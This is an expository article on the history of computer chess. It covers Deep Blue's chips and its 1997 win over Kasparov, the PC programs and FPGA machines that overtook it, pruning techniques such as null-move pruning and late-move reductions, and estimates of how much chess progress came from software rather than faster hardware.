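In an ordinary chess program, every new feature slows the search, so the programmer has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the lost speed. The chip detected its features in parallel and in a fixed time. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the patterns added between 1996 and 1997 therefore took no extra time. Finding good values for so many features was difficult, and the team set most of them by hand. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, played against the machine every day, taking back moves until a weakness appeared. Campbell then had to work out whether the search or the evaluation was at fault, and sometimes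 found that the machine's strange move was right.

One of Benjamin's ideas about rooks became a circuit in the new chip. Beginners' books recommend putting rooks on an open column, one with no pawns on it, but the opponent can put rooks there too, and the players often exchange them all. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls Benjamin explaining that it can be better to line up the pieces behind a pawn and open the column later, at the best moment. No existing feature covered this, so Hsu added one that gave a rook about half its open-column value when it stood behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn.

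The team also tried automatic tuning. Using one tool, they found that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, and Campbell and colleagues report some evidence that raising them improved the machine's play. Hsu remembered that raising the king-safety weights just before the 1997 match made them so high that bad scores all reached the same maximum. As a result, in the first game the machine could not distinguish a very unsafe king from an extremely unsafe one.

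### How fast was Deep Blue?

Hsu's figure of up to 40,000 ordinary instructions per position, at 2.5 million positions per second, comes to

40,000 × 2,500,000 = 100 billion instructions per second

for a single chip. This is the top of the range. In the presentation on the chip, Hsu gave 25 to 100 billion, and in 1995 the team had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position for the first version.

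The estimate covers the computation needed to imitate the chip in software, including work that a programmer would leave out. Hsu put the fastest commercial chess program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro at 7 to 14 percent of the chip's normal speed, or between 140,000 and 350,000 positions per second. The PC program must therefore have spent only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles on each position. It did much less work per position than the chip, which mattered only to the extent that the extra work improved the chip's play. Hsu said in 2005 that a machine might not need so much chess knowledge to beat Kasparov.

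Published speeds for the whole machine range from 100 million to a billion positions per second, because they measure different things:

| Positions per second | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| about 1 billion | all 480 chips working without a pause |
| 330 million | highest sustained speed in the 1997 match |
| 200 million | typical speed in quiet positions |
| 126 million | average over all searches longer than a minute in the 1997 match |
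| 100 million | typical speed in positions with long forcing lines |

Hsu gives Deep Blue's sustained speed as 200 million positions per second, the figure most often quoted. The average during the match, 126 million, is a better guide to what Kasparov faced. It is also fairly close to the 150 million that the team estimated in 1989 would be enough to equal him.

Deep Blue lost most of its peak speed because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors. The master was the main bottleneck, and chips often had to wait for work. Campbell and colleagues compared a single chip with a group of 24. The group was 18 times faster in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75 percent, but only 7 times faster in positions with many forcing lines, an efficiency of about 30 percent. For the full machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of 12 percent in quiet positions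 and 8 percent in tactical ones. At those rates, 480 chips did the work of 38 to 58 perfectly coordinated ones. Hsu believed that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

### Tests against PC programs

In early 1997 a design fault caused "phantom queens" to appear on the chip's internal chessboard, according to a Slashdot review of Hsu's memoir. One way to stop them was to switch off a feature that made the chip fast. The chip then ran at 70 percent of its clock speed and a tenth to a fifth of its normal efficiency, or 7 to 14 percent of its regular speed. This gave the team an unplanned experiment with the chip running at about the speed of the best PC programs.

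The team played this slowed-down chip against two of the top commercial programs running on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro, and it won all ten games. Hsu concluded with about 95 percent confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. This roughly agrees with the Elo formula, which gives a player with a lead of exactly 200 points a 0.76^10, or about 6 percent, chance of winning ten games in a row, ignoring draws.

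Another 30 games followed, some with a single chip and some with Deep Blue Jr., a smaller, 24-chip version of the machine. Over all 40 games, the IBM side scored 38 points, or 95 percent. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of about 510 rating points. Hsu gave a range of 300 to 500, depending on the rating formula. Only the first ten games compared the two sides at equal speed.

Hsu warned that this rating had "no bearing on the real playing strength". The commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, and the chips exploited the same ones repeatedly, so forty games against them gave less information than forty games against varied opponents. Campbell remembered the PC programs of 1997 as "trivial opponents" from which the team could learn nothing, so they turned to grandmasters. Deep Blue Jr. scored better than three to one against the grandmasters on the project, whose ratings averaged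 in the high 2500s. Hsu inferred a rating above 2700, which would place it among the ten best players in the world.

The ten games at equal speed are still informative because speed, the usual explanation for Deep Blue's strength, cannot account for the result. The chip must have won through better evaluation and search. A PC's processor could in principle have run a program with both, although a richer evaluation would have slowed the program down. *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) describes a version of the modern program Stockfish that runs on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, with an estimated rating of 3300, plus or minus 87.

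### The 1997 match

The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue then won the sixth in 19 moves, taking the match 3.5–2.5. It was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed, and the team received the last of the Fredkin prizes for it.

Features the team had added or strengthened since 1996 played a part in both wins. In the second game, Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a column that was still closed, as Benjamin had recommended, and Kasparov had to keep defending against the threat to open it. Hsu thought Kasparov could still have drawn, but that the long defence was exhausting. Kasparov could not explain some of Deep Blue's moves in that game and accused IBM of cheating. Campbell said in 2005 that newer computers could find practically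 all the moves, given enough time.

In the sixth game Kasparov chose an opening that allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for a pawn and an attack on his king. Deep Blue was then two pawns behind in material, but its evaluation put it about one pawn ahead because it valued the attack at three pawns. According to Hsu, the commercial programs of the time lost from the same position because they won back a pawn and gave up the attack. Hsu believed that even the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost.

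Kasparov's rating was about 2815, and a score of 3.5 out of 6 against him corresponds to a rating of about 2875. Hsu did not take the figure too seriously after only six games. By the formula that Heinz applied to Belle's experiments, the standard error of such a score is about 20 percentage points, so the result does not establish which side was stronger. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalls that even before the last game he expected the match to be drawn.

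### What the silicon fixed in place

The team could adjust the weights, but it could not change the list of features once the chips were made. "We're stuck with those patterns," Campbell said. If the team needed another feature, it could only look for a substitute among the 8,000 it had or patch the software, which had caused problems in Deep Thought 2. A new chip would have taken too much time and money. The rules of chess were also built into the chips. Campbell said a grandmaster could adapt to a small change in how pawns move, whereas Deep Blue would stop working and might need new hardware.

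The chips also had no transposition table, which made their search less efficient, although the software part of the search did have one. Search extensions may never end without a table, so the chip's extensions were limited, and it tested for singular moves only at the first position of its own search. Some experiments suggested that the machine would play much better if the full software extensions continued down to the quiescence search. Hsu thought it too risky to build them into the chip in the time available.

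Deep Blue also did not use null-move pruning, which abandons a line if one side would still stand well enough after passing its turn. According to Heinz, programs that tried to examine every line had lost their dominance around 1990, when this method became popular on microcomputers. The IBM team knew the early research but did not find it convincing enough to build into hardware, and relied on the machine's speed instead. This was partly a judgement about chess, and many programmers at the time would have disagreed with it. But a mistake was harder to correct in a chip than in software. A PC programmer could try null-move pruning and remove it if it did not help, while Hsu had to decide before the chips went to the factory. Campbell and colleagues later acknowledged that pruning might have improved the search significantly.

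Hsu had foreseen the general problem and given the chip a port for an external FPGA. The team could have used it to add a transposition table, new evaluation terms, more elaborate search control and null-move search. In theory, these additions could have brought the chips' search close to the software search in efficiency and complexity, but the team ran out of time and never used the port. After the match, IBM turned down Kasparov's request for a rematch and moved on to other research, and Hsu left to develop a faster chip for consumers.

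## Programs on ordinary PCs overtake chess machines, 1995–2009

In May 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a program on a desktop PC won the World Computer Chess Championship in Hong Kong, finishing ahead of Deep Blue's predecessor. The event had 24 programs and five rounds. According to Game-AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship*, Fritz, running on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Star Socrates each scored 4 points, and Fritz won the playoff. The IBM team came third with 3.5 points. Its entry was named "Deep Blue Prototype" but ran on Deep Thought 2 hardware because the new chips were not ready. HiTech, which used 64 custom chips, came eighth with 3 points.

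Five games are weak evidence of strength. The formula that Heinz applied to the Belle experiments gives IBM's score a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 0.20. That is one point out of five, and only half a point separated first place from third. The programmers were unhappy that luck mattered so much, and before the last round they asked for seven rounds at future events.

IBM's machine lost to Fritz in that last round. In a newsgroup post, *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* (1995), Hsu put the team's chance of winning the title at about 50 percent before the tournament and 90 percent before the final game, since the machine had easily beaten Fritz in test games. Fritz reached a known opening through an unusual order of moves. IBM's database of past games showed that castling was bad in that position, but the opening book the team had generated from it stopped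 one step too early, and the machine castled. Later it found a move that might have saved the game, but the telephone connection failed, and after the restart the machine had too little time to find the move again.

Besides bad luck, Deep Thought 2 suffered from a defect in its chips. They could not recognise a repeated position, which allows a player to claim a draw, so the machine detected repetitions about four plies late. In two of its five games it chose a move that allowed the opponent at least a draw by repetition. The chips had always had this defect, but Hsu wrote that no opponent had exploited it before, and he took this as a sign of how much other programs had improved. Fixing the defect required a new chip design. Hsu later reported that the 1996 Deep Blue chip still lacked a repetition detector, and that one made of about 20,000 logic gates was added in the 1997 version.

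### Hsu's chip for consumers

After Deep Blue's victory, Hsu wanted to put a chess chip inside the PC. Fotland (1998) reports in *Deep Blue chip talk* that Hsu was negotiating with IBM for the rights to the design and planned to sell a version of it. Hsu estimated that a new design, made with a 0.35-micron process instead of Deep Blue's 0.6-micron one, could search 30 million positions per second, at least twelve times as many as one Deep Blue chip. He also estimated that a few of these chips plugged into a PC might beat Kasparov. With 0.18-micron features and four chess processors on each chip, a single chip could be faster than the whole 1997 machine.

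In 1999 Hsu announced a start-up company to develop the chip and wrote that a desktop computer with it might defeat the world champion in a formal match "as early as the year 2000". There is no sign that the chip ever went on sale, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Blue 2 Chess Chip*, Hsu later worked at Microsoft. No program without a chess chip beat a world champion in a match until 2006.

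### Brutus and Hydra

FPGAs made chess hardware cheaper to build, since the owner can rewire one without paying for a new chip. In the early 2000s the chess programmer Christian Donninger, known as Chrilly, began writing a chess design for an FPGA card that fitted into a standard PC. ChessBase, the Hamburg company that publishes Fritz, funded the project, called Brutus, and hoped to sell a version eventually. Brutus scored 50 percent in its first public tournament, in Paderborn, Germany.

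Brutus's successor, Hydra, was a much larger machine sponsored by the PAL group in Abu Dhabi. *The Chess Monster Hydra* (Donninger and Lorenz, 2004) describes a division of labour similar to Deep Blue's. A cluster of conventional processors searched the positions near the root of the tree, and FPGA cards searched those near the leaves. In an early version, the cluster had four PCs, later eight, with two processors each. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, each processor handed the last three plies, the quiescence search and all the evaluation to its FPGA card, typically 100,000 times per second.

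Donninger and Lorenz also point out that the cards let them add sophisticated chess knowledge without slowing the search. In a forum post on chess hardware, Steffan explained that extra terms make the circuit larger and may lower its clock speed slightly, but do not add clock cycles. Deep Blue's chips had the same advantage, but Donninger could keep adding new features, which was impossible with Deep Blue's chips once they were manufactured.

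However, the design took up 75 percent of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small blocks that perform its logic (18,403 of 24,576, by the Chess Programming Wiki's count). Additional chess knowledge left the speed unchanged only as long as it fitted into the remaining tables.

Hydra's results against commercial programs were good but not overwhelming. The Chessgames database page *Hydra (Computer)* lists eight games against Shredder, a leading PC program, played in Abu Dhabi in 2004. Hydra won three and drew five, scoring 5.5 out of 8. This corresponds to an Elo lead of about 137 points, with a wide margin of error. In the same year, Hydra lost two correspondence games to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence chess grandmaster.

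Hydra's most famous result came in London in June 2005, when it beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) says the machine had 32 processors, while IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) says it had 64 computers, each with a 3.06 GHz Intel Xeon. The lower number is more likely for this match, because the Hydra team told ChessBase ten days beforehand that its larger machine had 32 processors.

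Hydra's score of 5.5 out of 6 against Adams corresponds to a lead of about 417 rating points, but six games are too few to establish such a lead. The statistician Jeff Sonas, allowing for the small number of games, gave Hydra a performance rating of about 2850. By the same method, he gave Deep Blue 2806 for its 1997 match. Adams had also prepared less than Kasparov and Kramnik had for their matches against computers. The grandmaster John Nunn noted that Adams could not have practised against a copy of Hydra, because it was a machine, not a program on a disc. The chess writer Mig Greengard accepted that Hydra was the strongest chess machine yet, but found no moves in the games that were beyond strong software.

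Nunn was more impressed by an event in Bilbao the previous October. Hydra and Fritz each scored 3.5 out of 4 there against leading grandmasters, though Fritz was running on a laptop from a local department store.

### Fritz against the world champion

In 2002 Deep Fritz, the version of Fritz for several processors, played Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's world title two years earlier. The eight-game match in Bahrain ended 4–4.

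From about 2004, ChessBase's programmers added knowledge to Fritz's evaluation so that it favoured better squares for its pieces. The company's co-founder Frederic Friedel told IEEE Spectrum that Fritz used to shuffle its pieces in quiet positions, choosing a strange move because it scored a millionth of a pawn higher than a natural one. The programmers expected the change to make Fritz somewhat weaker against other computers, and Friedel recalled Ken Thompson's joke that no amount of knowledge makes up for losing one move of search depth. But the added knowledge did not make Fritz measurably weaker than its rivals.

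Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, recounts that Kramnik received the program many months before the match and could see its opening book on the screen during the games. Kasparov had neither advantage against Deep Blue. Deep Fritz still won 4–2, with two wins and four draws (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006).

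Kramnik had at least a draw in the second game, but he offered an exchange of queens, overlooked a mate in one move, and lost. Had he drawn that game, the match score would have been 3.5–2.5, the same as in Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. His loss in the last game did not come from a simple blunder. ChessBase (2006) reports that commentators laughed at several of the program's manoeuvres but gradually came to understand them.

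Friedel's photograph of the screen in the second game shows Deep Fritz searching 9.46 million positions per second on a commercial server. That is about a twentieth of the 200 million usually quoted for Deep Blue, and a thirteenth of the 126 million that Deep Blue averaged in its match. The server had no chess circuits, but it was a fast computer for its time. The best PC programs of 1997 searched only 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, so better software does not explain all the progress since then.

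The same screen showed an 18-ply search completed in 28 seconds, with the longest lines reaching 53 plies. Deep Blue had needed three minutes for about 12 plies. Deep Fritz searched deeper while examining far fewer positions, which was possible only because it skipped or shortened most of the lines that Deep Blue examined in full.

### Null-move pruning and late-move reductions

Two methods did much of this work in the PC programs of the period. Null-move pruning, which the Deep Blue team had decided against, relies on the fact that it is nearly always an advantage in chess to have the move. Suppose a program is due to search a position ten plies deep:

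1. It lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid in a real game.
2. It searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth, such as seven plies instead of the nine that would remain after a real move.
3. If the score is still at or above beta, the bound beyond which the opponent would avoid the position altogether, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well and abandons the position.
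4. Otherwise, it searches the real moves as usual.

If each ply multiplies the work by six, a search two plies shallower takes one thirty-sixth as much work. A failed test therefore wastes only about 3 percent of the work needed to search one real move to full depth, while a successful one saves nearly all the work on that position. The test succeeds often, because a search that examines every legal move reaches many positions where one side has just given away a piece.

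The null-move test gives the wrong answer in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move harms the player who has to make it and passing would be best. Zugzwang is rare while many pieces remain on the board but common in endings with only kings and pawns, so programs usually switch the test off there. The shallower search can also miss a threat that takes several moves to carry out.

Late-move reductions depend on move order. A program tries the most promising moves first, and if there is a cutoff, the first move usually causes it. If the first few moves cause no cutoff, the later ones are unlikely to be better. The program therefore searches the first three or four moves to full depth and the rest one or more plies less deeply. If a later move scores better than expected, the program searches it again to full depth. Most programs exempt captures and checks because a shallow search is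 most likely to misjudge them.

Suppose a position has 35 moves, none of which causes a cutoff, and a full search of each move takes one unit of work. Searching them all fully takes 35 units. If the program searches four moves fully and the other 31 two plies less deeply, at 1/36 of a unit each, the total is 4 + 31/36, or about 4.9 units, plus any repeated searches. The program applies the same rule at every later position, so the savings multiply with depth.

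Late-move reductions make a program search unpromising lines less deeply. Deep Thought's singular extensions served a similar purpose by searching forcing lines more deeply, which left less time for all the others. Both methods depend on guesses about which moves matter, and a programmer has to test such guesses in thousands of games, which is far easier in software than in custom hardware.

### Fewer positions, more plies

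The combined effect of such methods shows in the effective branching factor, the number by which each extra ply multiplies the positions searched. If a program searches N positions with a branching factor of b, it reaches a depth of roughly

depth = log N / log b

A machine that searches a billion positions with a branching factor of 4 reaches a depth of about 15 plies (9 / 0.602). A program with a branching factor of 2.5 reaches about 19 plies (7.602 / 0.398) by searching only 40 million positions, one twenty-fifth as many. Without better pruning, the machine would have to search about 275 billion positions to reach 19 plies.

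Faster hardware also adds more depth to a program with a lower branching factor. Doubling the speed adds half a ply when the branching factor is 4 and three quarters of a ply when it is 2.5. A PC program with good pruning therefore gained more depth from each new generation of processors than a machine without such pruning would have from the same speedup.

Those figures are invented, but the same calculation works for the two real machines. Deep Fritz searched about 265 million positions in 28 seconds, at 9.46 million per second, which over 18 plies is an average factor of 2.9 per ply. Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes, at its match average of 126 million per second, which over 12.2 plies is a factor of 7.1. Both factors are rough because the position counts include quiescence search and extensions, and Deep Blue's count also includes work that its 480 chips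 duplicated.

The search depths reported by Deep Blue and Deep Fritz are not equivalent. In a 12-ply search, Deep Blue examined every line to at least about that depth, except those that alpha-beta could safely skip. A heavily pruned program that reports 18 plies has searched only its preferred lines that far and may have left others several plies short. Because a pruned ply adds less playing strength than a full one, Deep Fritz's six extra plies cannot be converted into rating points at Thompson's 200 per ply. A programmer can find out whether the pruning is worthwhile only by playing games with and without it.

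Searching 18 plies deep did not make up for all the chess knowledge Deep Fritz lacked. In the first game in Bonn, it entered an ending with a bishop against Kramnik's knight and scored the position as equal throughout. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who annotated the game for Friedel's article, thought Kramnik could win simply by walking his king across the board. The plan took too many moves for the program's search to detect the danger. Kramnik also missed the plan, and the game was drawn.

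### Rybka and the Freestyle tournaments

By the time of the Bonn match, Fritz was no longer the leading program. Rybka, written by the international master Vasik Rajlich, had won the Paderborn tournament in 2005 and the CCT-8 event early in 2006 (Crowther 2006, *The Week in Chess 597*). It won at Paderborn again in December 2006, with 6.5 points out of 7 (Chess Programming Wiki, *IPCCC 2006*).

Hydra did not play in those events, but both it and Rybka took part in the Freestyle tournaments, a series of internet events that PAL, Hydra's sponsor, helped to organise from 2005. Freestyle players could use any help they liked. Most were "centaurs", humans who consulted one or more programs, while others let a program play alone. Hydra usually appeared under the name Zor_Champ. Its results were as follows:

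| Event | Hydra's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005, main tournament | 16 processors, playing alone | 3.5 out of 8, 24th |
| June 2005, main tournament | 32 processors, with human help | 4 out of 8, 16th |
| March 2006, qualifier | 64 processors | 6 out of 8, 2nd |
| April 2006, final | Zor_Champ | 1st |
| June 2006, qualifier | Zor_Champ | 5.5 out of 8, absent from the tie-breaks |
| September–October 2006, qualifier | Zor_Champ | 5.5 out of 8, 8th |
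| October 2006, final | Zor_Champ | 3 out of 9, last |

The 2005 results came less than three weeks before the Adams match. In ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the Hydra team explained that it had installed the 32-processor version only two days before the tournament started and had not fully tested it. The team reported no such problem with the smaller machine.

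Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, reports that Vigi Varkey, an unknown programmer from India, won the March 2006 qualifier with 7.5 points out of 8 by letting Rybka play alone on a 3.2 GHz Pentium. Hydra, with its 64 processors, finished a point and a half behind. Nickel (2006), in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, lists Zor_Champ, Hydra's side, as the winner of the final a few weeks later, ahead of Rajlich playing with Rybka's help. The Chessgames page *Zor Champ (Computer)* has a game from that final in which Hydra's side beat a Rybka entry in 87 moves.

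In the October final, Hydra scored two points in its first three games but only one in the next six. Two of its losses were to Rybka playing without human help, once for the Greek player Nebula and once for Icy45 from Finland, who had given up on centaur play after six rounds. In *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, Nickel (2006) could not explain the collapse but reported that some spectators suspected a substitute was playing under Zor_Champ's name.

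That suspicion is one of several reasons why these games do not settle whether Hydra or Rybka was stronger. Nickel (2006), in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports widespread rumours that Zor_Champ's operator combined Hydra with other programs, so a given move might not have come from Hydra. The Rybka players used different computers and opening books. Each event also had only seven to nine rounds, and the games were much faster than in a normal match. Chessgames lists 31 games under Hydra's own name, none against Rybka. The two apparently never played a match on equal terms, with each program choosing its own moves on known hardware.

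The results show that a program anyone could buy was at least competitive with a 64-processor machine built around custom chess circuits. Rybka's users could also add processors of their own. At the sixth Freestyle tournament, in June 2007, a 32-processor computer running Rybka alone came first in the qualifier, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It needed no FPGA cards. It came sixth in the final, and Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that Rajlich's own team won.

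Hydra's career had no formal public end. The games under its own name stop in 2005, after the Adams match. In 2008, visitors to its Chessgames page were asking whether it was still active, and by 2010 one had declared it dead.

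## How much of the change came from software and how much from faster processors

The programs that overtook the chess machines had better search methods than the programs of 1997, but they also ran on much faster processors. Tournament results show only the combined effect. Separating the two requires running a program on a computer from a different period, or giving it the amount of computation that such a computer could have done.

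### Christiano's two tests

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for carrying them out. Both tests start with two leading programs from different periods, each with a typical computer of its time.

1. The old program runs on the old computer. The tester reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well.
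2. The new program runs on the new computer. The tester increases the old program's compute until the two play equally well.

In Christiano's invented example, the new program needs only 1 percent of the old computer's computing power in the first test, which means software has improved a hundredfold. In the second test, the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power, which means software has improved ten-thousandfold. Both answers can be right because programmers write for the computers they have. The second test measures adaptation to bigger computers as well as better ideas, while the first measures mainly the ideas and may understate them, since hardly anyone still tries to improve play on slow machines.

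Such a difference can arise because the savings from a lower branching factor multiply with depth. In *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, one participant put the factor at 4 for the early 1990s and 2 for 2008. That reduction makes the search about a thousand times smaller at 10 plies and a million times smaller at 20, and the participant credited software with the larger gain. Another participant, Uri Blass, objected that programs that prune more play worse at the same depth.

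The forum post *Some fun with Komodo 8* reports a measurement that avoids this objection. Shredder 6, from 2002, and Komodo 8, from 2014, played 100 games with both programs limited to 10 plies. They were about equal in strength, with Komodo scoring 48 percent, but Shredder examined an average of 2.33 million positions per search, about 36 times as many as Komodo's 64,000.

### A modern program on old computers

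Michael Hippke had already run a version of the first test in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which examined how much stronger existing computers could have played chess with better algorithms, a gap called the hardware overhang. Hippke played 10,000 games between Stockfish 8 (released in 2016), slowed-down copies of it and several older programs, and set Stockfish's speed by limiting the number of positions it could search.

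Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at the speed of a 2019 computer. Its rating fell to 2850, roughly Kasparov's level in 1997, when it ran at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486DX4 processor, which Intel introduced in 1994, executes about 70 million. On this estimate, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if a program as good as Stockfish 8 had existed. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

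Instructions per second are a poor guide to how fast a chess program runs, so Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors. This moved the estimated date of the earliest hardware on which Stockfish could play at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level in about 2006, so software still lagged behind what the hardware allowed by around ten years.

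The new date may be too late. Interpolating in Hippke's table gives about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850. A good PC of 1997 could search about that many in one second, but Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes per move. At that pace, 460 positions per second would be enough, and Hippke lists a 386 processor from 1989 at 1,000 positions per second. Carlini's estimate of 3300 for a modern Stockfish on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro also suggests a longer overhang. However, a 386 had very little memory, and a rating of 2850 among computers may not equal Kasparov's 2850 among humans.

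### What a doubling of speed is worth

To compare software with hardware, one needs to know how many rating points a faster processor adds. Ken Thompson's work with Belle suggested about 100 per doubling, and programmers on forums later used 60 or 70. Hippke's revised post has a series for Stockfish 8, and the discussion below it adds one for Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013. In each series the program played against a copy of itself with half as many positions per move. These are some of the results:

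| Positions per move | Houdini 3, Elo gained | Stockfish 8, Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| from 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | – |
| from 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| from 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| from 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| from 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| from 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| from 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| from 9 to 17 million | – | 14 |

The Stockfish figures are rounded to the nearest step and are less regular than Houdini's. Hippke played only 100 games per step at the higher speeds. Heinz's formula then gives an even score a standard error of 5 percentage points, or about 35 rating points, though frequent draws make it smaller. A single gain of 14 or 28 points therefore means little. But the top four doublings together gained only 97 points, compared with 280 if each had gained 70.

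Part of the flattening comes from the game itself. Regan notes that a strong program could probably draw some games even against a perfect opponent, which limits how high ratings can go. If it drew one game in ten and lost the rest, it would score 5 percent, and perfect play would be only about 510 points above it. Tuning also matters. Hippke explained in the discussion that developers tune programs for competitions with long games but test most changes in very fast ones. Programs search millions of positions per move in both, and nobody optimizes them for far fewer.

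The strength gained from a given speedup therefore depends on the starting speed. A thousandfold speedup, about ten doublings, took Houdini from 2,000 to 2 million positions per move and added more than 1,800 points. The same speedup starting from 2 million would add far less.

### An old program on modern computers

For the second test, Hippke first looked for a program from the 1990s. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that early versions of Fritz could not communicate with modern testing software. Rebel 6 could, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish. A score of zero shows that one program is much weaker, but not by how much. Testers usually solve this by adding opponents of intermediate strength, which one TalkChess participant compared to measuring a building one storey at a time.

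Hippke instead compared two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute (between 30 and 35) to match Stockfish 13. To measure hardware progress over the same eight years, Hippke chose a good processor costing less than $1,000 from each year. Stockfish searched 10 million positions per second on the 2013 processor and 78 million on the 2021 one, about eight times as many. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by only 189 points.

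Hippke credited hardware with 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software with 50 to 70 percent. He gave ranges because two measures of the total progress differ. The two Stockfish versions were 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit new versions against old ones, but only 379 points apart on the CCRL, a rating list with many different programs. The 189 points gained from faster hardware are 30 percent of the first figure and 50 percent of the second.

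This calculation probably gives software too little credit. The CCRL and the Stockfish team both compare programs at equal computing power, so their gaps contain no hardware progress at all. The 189 points should be added to the gap before taking a share:

| Source of the gap | Gap at equal compute | Software's share, Hippke | Software's share with hardware added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL | 379 | 50% | 379 / 568 = 67% |
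| Stockfish team | 631 | 70% | 631 / 820 = 77% |

The compute figures lead to a similar estimate without relying on a rating list. Software contributed a factor of 32, which is five doublings, and faster processors contributed a factor of eight, which is three. Software therefore supplied five of the eight doublings, or 63 percent.

Converting the rating gaps into compute also gives different answers for the two lists. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a study of how research effort produces progress, converts a gap of D rating points into a compute factor of e^(D/143), so each doubling of compute adds about 99 points. By this formula, the CCRL gap corresponds to a factor of 14 and the Stockfish team's to a factor of 82. Hippke measured a factor of 32 directly, which lies between them.

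All these shares describe one program over eight years and include an unusual jump in 2020, when Stockfish 12 began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain from that release at about 130 points.

### Hyatt's case for hardware

Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz and later the open-source program Crafty, argued in the TalkChess discussion that faster hardware accounted for most of the improvement. He asked those who disagreed to name a major new technique since 1995, and tested the two strongest candidates by removing them from Crafty. Removing either null-move pruning or late-move reductions lowered the program's rating by about 40 points, and removing both lowered it by about 120. These gains are much smaller than those from a decade of faster processors.

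H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, noticed that the two techniques overlap. Adding either one to a version with neither gains 80 points, but adding the second gains only 40 more. Removing one technique at a time therefore understates how much each one would have helped the first programmer who used it.

Hyatt's result also depended on a narrow definition of software progress. Hyatt explained in the same discussion that only new ideas that could help every program counted, and many of Crafty's improvements came from tuning old ideas. But tuning makes a program stronger on the same computer, so any comparison with hardware should count it as software progress.

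A later comparison by Hyatt, from 2010, included tuning. According to the blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, he found that the then-current Crafty was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version on the same hardware. The post compares this gain with a thousandfold increase in processor speed, or about ten doublings. If each doubling adds 70 points, hardware contributes 700 points and software accounts for 34 percent of the combined gain. At 35 points per doubling, software's share is 51 percent.

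But Crafty was not the leading program, and Blass pointed out that others had improved more. In tests by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, Rybka 3 ran on one 1.2 GHz processor and scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II. Both opponents ran on four 2.4 GHz cores and were stronger than the best program of 2005, so Blass concluded that software had gained more than a factor of ten in three years.

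In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tried a more extreme handicap after hearing a grandmaster say that programs had not improved in ten years. He ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone and Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop PC about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Silver had to enter the moves by hand, so there were only six games, and a reader objected that a 2006 program might not make full use of a 2014 processor. But with a processor 50 times faster, Shredder could have used it quite inefficiently and still had a hardware advantage.

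Hyatt's side had a better argument that some software gains depend on better hardware, which one participant called a "synergistic effect". Large transposition tables needed cheap memory, and some pruning methods may help more in deep searches. This is close to the adaptation that Christiano later tried to measure. Don, another participant, doubted that a programmer who travelled back in time with modern knowledge could gain more than a couple of years of hardware progress would bring. Hippke's overhang of about ten years suggests that this was too pessimistic.

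### Rating records over several decades

Longer records cover more of the history, but under less controlled conditions. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points per year over four decades. The evidence was consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain, but Grace called the estimates very noisy. Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one handicap stone per year, with roughly half of the improvement coming from hardware. A Go program of middling strength won about 65 percent of its games against a copy with half the compute, and doubling the compute helped stronger programs less.

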